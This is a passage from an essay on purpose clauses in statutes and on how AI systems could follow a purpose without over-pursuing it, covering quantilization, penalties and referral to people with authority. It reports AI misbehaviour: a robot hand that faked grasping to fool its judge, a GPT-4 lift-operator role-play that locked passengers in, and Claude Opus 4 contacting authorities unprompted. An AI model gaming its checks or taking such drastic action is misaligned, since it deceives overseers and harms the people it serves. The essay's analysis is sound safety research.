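All of this assumes that a court errs when it reaches an outcome the enactors would have refused. Some important theories of interpretation reject that assumption. William Eskridge argues that courts should interpret statutes dynamically, so that their meaning can develop as society and the surrounding law change. Manning describes the version Eskridge wrote with Philip Frickey as practical reasoning that weighs many factors and doesn't depend on finding a decision the legislature actually made. Like the textualists, Eskridge and Frickey think the record almost never reveals why each member voted as he did.

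Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, holds that a statute's purpose has a subjective part, which is what its authors intended, and an objective part, which reflects the aims of a reasonable author and the basic values of the legal system. In his view, the judge balances the two to choose among the meanings the words can bear, and the authors' intentions count for less as the statute ages.

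Suppose the river statute is fifty years old. A city that barely existed when the statute passed now gets its drinking water from the river. Most of the factories have closed, and everyone who voted for the bill has left office. The agency raises stringency to 10, which the towns' representatives would once have refused. It isn't obvious why their refusal should still matter, since their authority came from the voters who elected them, and today's voters have elected other people. *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* offers one way to explain this by attributing intent to the legislature as an entity that lasts over time. On that view, the expectations of the members who voted may be a poor guide decades later.

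A good democratic answer is that today's legislature could raise the limits itself, and if it can't find the votes, that may be because some group still objects. But a group may also be able to block a change only because the system has many veto points, and then the old bargain survives without majority support. Neither side can win by pointing out that an outcome exceeds what the enactors accepted, because they disagree about how much that matters.

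If Eskridge or Barak is right, such outcomes aren't always mistakes, but much of the argument about purpose clauses still holds. An agency that raises stringency to 10 can't defend the decision as simply what the legislature agreed to, and has to show why the change is justified now. A clause that reads "to reduce pollution" doesn't provide that justification, because it would support 12 or 20 just as well.

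The clause also remains incomplete whatever the new target is. If the agency should serve the present public, strict limits still burden part of that public, and the clause omits that burden. Pursuing the clause hard enough could leave today's citizens worse off, even if what the old blocs wanted no longer matters. Eskridge and Barak seem to accept this, because both tell judges to weigh several considerations against one another. They defend going beyond what the enactors wanted, but that is different from defending the pursuit of a single stated aim without limit.

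Their case is also much stronger for old statutes than for new ones. If the river bill passed last year, the towns' representatives are still in office, the costs they feared have hardly changed, and voters have had no chance to replace anyone. An agency that chose 10 now could not explain its choice by the passage of time, and it would be overruling representatives whose votes the bill had needed only months earlier.

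## How could a purpose guide an AI system without being over-pursued?

Some researchers want AI systems to follow the law, which would require them to read statutes, including their purpose clauses. An AI system can compare far more readings than the handful that lawyers present to a court, so it could put much more optimisation pressure on a purpose than a judge usually does.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on legal alignment, which it defines as designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. In one strand, a system obeys the laws that would bind a person in its place, so a coding agent that builds a website would respect copyright. In another, the system uses lawyers' methods of interpretation to apply its own instructions.

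In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) proposes that AI systems learn people's goals from law, because developers can't write down how much people would value every action in every situation. He argues that democratically made law is the most legitimate record of a society's values, although it partly reflects who has held power.

### What the proposals make of purpose

Nay recognizes that proxies can fail. He describes a robot hand that researchers trained to grasp a ball, with a person judging its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. He also cites evidence that more capable systems can score higher on a proxy while doing worse on the true goal. In his introduction, he applies these warnings to the reward functions that developers write, and presents law as a better source of goals. But a developer who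 turned a purpose clause into a reward function would face the same problem, because the clause also leaves out things that people care about. Nay includes statutory interpretation among the tools that AI should borrow, which would help if a system learned from it to read the clause together with the rest of the statute.

Kolt and colleagues treat the choice between textualism and purposivism as one for an AI system's designers. In one of their examples, a user asks a system to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts, and the system has a standing instruction to "respect privacy". They suggest that the system look at similar past cases and consider what the instruction is meant to achieve.

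In discussing the letter and spirit of the law, they worry that a system will obey the words and ignore the purpose. They also cite Goodhart's law, but about tests of legal compliance, which developers might learn to pass without making their systems more lawful. Their discussion of enforcement comes closest to the problem of over-pursuit. Legislators usually expect officials to enforce a law only some of the time, so a self-driving car that never broke the speed limit, even in a medical emergency, could disrupt practices that the public accepts. This example concerns a rule applied too strictly, but the reasoning extends to purposes. A legislator who voted for a statute "to reduce pollution" probably expected it to be enforced by an agency with limited staff and some reluctance to close factories.

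### Do models agree about what a written rule requires?

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently language models apply 56 rules adapted from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its chatbot Claude. Five open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, judged whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, the share was above 85%.

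Unanimity among five models is a demanding standard. If each model independently departed from a common view 13% of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the cases, so some of the disagreement may be noise. The models were also applying a company's rules, which had no operative provisions around them and weren't the product of a bargain, so the result doesn't show how models would read a statute's purpose clause. Disagreement is also different from over-pursuit, because five models could agree on a reading that goes too far.

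The researchers also asked each model to judge the same answers again, once under a "Narrow" instruction modelled on textualism and once under a "Broad" one modelled on purposivism. Where the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict the model had given without any instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average. The broad reading won outright for a rule about minimising existential risks and another about supporting life, liberty and personal security, both of which read much like purpose clauses. Most models leaned towards the narrow reading for some other rules, including one that required answers to be ethical and avoid toxicity.

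A broad reading can lead to surprising behaviour, though it isn't necessarily excessive. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities when it detected seriously immoral conduct by a user. *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a blog post by Nadeem, He and colleagues about their study, suggests that this behaviour may have come from a rule favouring answers that are "less risky for humanity in the long run". The paper itself, however, concedes that a causal link is hard to draw.

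No published experiment appears to have given a model a statute's purpose as its goal and then increased the optimization pressure. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) measures whether AI agents obey intellectual property law, and *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) includes the choice between text and purpose among its questions about legal theory. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) is closer, because it studies rules whose words and purpose diverge. In one story, a flat's owner bans shoes to keep the floor clean, and a visitor walks in barefoot with filthy feet. People's judgements about whether a visitor has broken such a rule depend on both the words and the purpose. But the story doesn't test how far anyone would go to keep the floor clean, and a system with that goal might refuse to admit visitors at all.

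He and colleagues report one conversation that does resemble over-pursuit. GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger had told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, it locked them in the lift to keep them safe, and released them only after deciding that confinement had become the greater risk. A single role-play is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

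A proper test could use something like the river statute. Researchers would give a model the full text and ask it to set a limit on discharges, first telling it only to avoid defeating the purpose and then telling it to achieve the purpose as fully as possible. They would compare its answers with a record, hidden from the model, of the terms the negotiators accepted.

### Settling for enough of a purpose

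Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. One simple limit is to satisfice, which means accepting any option that scores well enough. In the river example, a system might accept any reading that removes at least 20% of the pollution. Stringencies of 4 and 16 would both pass, so the system, like a court that uses purpose as a filter, would need some other reason to choose between them.

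Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, uses random choice to limit how far a system pursues a proxy. The designer starts with a range of ordinary options, ranks them by the proxy, and has the system pick at random from the top fraction, *q*. The average harm that the proxy overlooks is then at most 1/*q* times what it would be for a random pick from the whole range. Choosing from the top half, for example, can at most double that average.

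Suppose the admissible readings of the river statute are the even-numbered stringency levels from 2 to 16, all equally likely. The table compares the two blocs' average joint gain with what they would gain if the range stopped at 8.

| How the system chooses | Readings from 2 to 16 | Readings from 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The strictest reading | −24 | 72 |
| At random from the strictest half | 22 | 74 |
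| At random from all of them | 46 | 70 |

With the wider range of admissible readings, quantilization does much better than maximising, but ignoring the purpose altogether does better still. With the narrower range, the choice of method makes little difference, and even maximising gives better results than any method with the wider range. The range of admissible readings therefore affects the results more than the method does.

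The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Across the wider range, the towns of bloc B are on average 70 worse off than with no law (counting gains as zero), so the guarantee allows an average loss of up to 140 for the top half. The actual loss is 134. Of the six combinations in the table, B would have accepted only a random pick from the narrower range, which is worth an average of 10 to it.

Anyone who controls the range of readings can defeat the method. If a litigant persuaded the system to consider readings of 18 and 20 as well, the average joint gain from the strictest half would drop from 22 to −32. Taylor's method therefore needs a starting range with independent grounds for trust, such as the readings experienced lawyers would give before they knew which side they were on.

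Random choice is also awkward in law, because two towns with identical sewage works could receive different limits. Courts already tolerate some of this, since they often assign cases to judges at random and judges differ. But each judge has to give reasons for the result, and drawing the number 14 at random is not a reason to set the limit at 14. An agency could reduce the unfairness by drawing once and applying the result to every town, though it would still have trouble defending the number.

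### Operative text as a boundary

The most natural way to narrow the range of readings is for a system to first list those that the operative provisions permit, and only then ask which of them serves the purpose. Stack's canon for courts and his advice to agencies both include this restriction. The Federal Reserve Board lost its case about nonbank banks because it ignored a precise definition.

Even precise words can be harder to apply than they look. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. When run on the same driving data, the programs differed considerably in the number and type of citations they issued. A speed limit is about as exact as a law can be, so "appropriate" limits on discharges would allow much more variation. If nothing else in the river statute restricted that word, the boundary would exclude hardly any of the readings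 in the table.

If the same model decides what the words permit and then pursues the purpose, its tendency to read broadly could widen the permitted range before the search begins. Developers could have a separate system set the boundary, tell it to read narrowly, and hide the purpose scores from it. This would probably help with numerical thresholds. But some limits can't be understood without the purpose, as with the old declaration of war that nobody thinks exempts today's president, so separating the two tasks completely would produce some foolish boundaries.

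### Staying close to accepted readings

Where the words leave a wide range, a developer could make the system pay for moving away from readings that courts and officials already accept. Suppose the accepted stringency is 4, and the system maximises

*x* − λ(*x* − 4)²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. It chooses 4 + 1/(2λ), which is 6 if λ is 1/4 and 12 if λ is 1/16. The penalty prevents extreme results only if somebody sets it correctly, and that requires some idea of where the trouble starts. In the reward-model experiments, a KL penalty often did little that stopping early would not have done.

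The legal counterpart is *stare decisis*, the doctrine that courts should follow earlier rulings. One advantage is that many people contributed to those rulings, often after hearing from both sides. But a system that measured from its own latest decision could drift upwards in small steps, as a court can. Measuring from the original 4 would stop the drift but preserve any mistake in that figure. A statute passed last month may have no accepted reading to measure from.

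He and colleagues use a similar penalty for a different task, rewriting rules so that interpreters agree about them. In one version, they train a model to suggest new wording and reward it with

(1 − β) × agreement + β × closeness to the original wording.

Agreement is the average consistency of twelve interpreters, which are one model given twelve different instructions based on legal theories and canons. Closeness depends on how many characters have changed. This is a crude measure of how much the meaning has changed, since deleting "not" can reverse it by removing only three characters.

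One original rule required answers to "minimize overall threats to humanity". The revision requires them to "prioritize actions that reduce" global risks and harm, and the measure of disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033. A rule about long-term risks changed in the same way. Both revisions replaced a requirement to make risk as low as possible with a requirement only to reduce it. Australia's parliament made roughly the opposite change when it replaced "would promote" with "would best achieve". Two rules are not much evidence, but they suggest that interpreters may find it easier to agree on whether an action serves a purpose than on which action serves it best.

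Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the researchers acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that decisions match what the rule's drafters intended. A purpose clause rewritten this way might produce very consistent decisions that no bloc had agreed to.

### Several accounts of the bargain

A system could keep several accounts of what the enactors agreed, rather than relying on one, and choose the reading whose worst result across them is best. In the river example, the joint gain peaks at 12, 6 or 3, depending on whether the towns' cost is half of *x*², *x*² or 2*x*². The highest cost always gives the lowest joint gain, so the system would choose 3.

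This is safe if the towns' costs really are that high. If they are half of *x*², the blocs get 71.5 when they could have had 112. The method also gives the most pessimistic account great influence over the result. If a factory owner added a fourth account, with a cost of 6*x*², the system would drop back to 1.

A less cautious version compares each choice's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best result under each account. With the three original accounts, a stringency of 6 has a regret of 18 if costs are high, 18 if they are low and 0 if they are in the middle. Any other choice has a regret above 18 under at least one account. The system therefore picks 6, but only because the regrets under the high and low accounts happen to be equal there. Both versions still have to calculate a joint gain, so a rule that rejects any reading B might have refused would better suit someone who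 wants to protect B's consent. Under the highest cost, that rule would exclude any stringency above about 4.5.

Criminal courts apply a rough version of the worst-case approach. Under the rule of lenity, a court that can't resolve a serious doubt about a criminal statute reads it in the defendant's favour, partly to avoid punishing someone the legislature never meant to punish. The rule suits criminal law because wrongful punishment is usually the graver error. In a pollution case, a mistake could hurt people on either side, and it is less clear which error is worse.

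Keeping several accounts at least makes the uncertainty visible. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises the use of language models to find the "ordinary meaning" of disputed legal terms, which the American judge Kevin Newsom has tried. A single confident answer can look like a fact and hide the rival readings the case is about. A system that reported "3, 6 or 12, depending on what the towns were expected to pay" would be more useful to a judge than one that reported only 6.

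### Referral to someone with authority

When the accounts conflict, the system could stop and ask. US federal courts sometimes do this by sending an unsettled question of state law to the state's highest court. Kolt and colleagues similarly recommend that AI assistants handling a user's money act only within the authority the user gave them and ask for clarification when necessary. The lift operator in the role-play could have called the building's manager before locking anyone in.

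A developer needs a threshold for referring cases to people. A system that referred every case with any disagreement would ask about more than half of the conversations under each of those 20 rules, and the people answering would soon be overwhelmed or stop reading carefully. One measure of disagreement, used by He and colleagues, is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of interpreters who give each verdict. For a yes-or-no question, with logarithms to base 2, entropy runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when they split evenly. They treat a case as hard if it scores 0.9 or more, which with twelve interpreters requires at least four dissenters.

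This trigger would miss errors that the interpreters share. If every model reads "to reduce pollution" as a command to reduce it as far as possible, the entropy is zero and the case isn't referred. A developer could add a second trigger based on the stakes, regardless of agreement, such as one that refers any reading that would cost a town more than the subsidy it received.

The value of referral also depends on who answers. An ordinary user has no authority to settle what a statute requires, and a representative of the downstream bloc would approve 16. An agency head or a court has the authority, but may treat the purpose clause just as the system does. If officials approve nearly everything the system proposes, their review adds little judgement.

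### The cost of holding back

Each of these safeguards can make a statute too weak. Another of the revised rules replaced "discourage and oppose" torture with "not promote or condone" it. Interpreters disagreed less about the new version, but an answer that ignores torture satisfies it. The damage can be greater with statutes. If the Supreme Court had refused to consider purpose in *King v. Burwell*, the health insurance law might have wrecked the markets it was meant to improve.

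In the river model, too little enforcement can do the two blocs as much harm as too much, but the harm falls on the other bloc. At a stringency of 0, the towns collect their subsidy, the river stays as dirty as before, and bloc A gets nothing from a statute that needed its votes to pass.

Checking whether any bloc would have refused the outcome doesn't catch this failure, because A's gain never falls below zero. But suppose that, to get the bill through, A had backed an unrelated bill that B wanted and lost 30 by doing so. A would then have refused any stringency below 2.5. An interpreter who knew only what the towns had feared couldn't find that lower limit, and might approve a reading of 2 as cautious even though A would have refused it.
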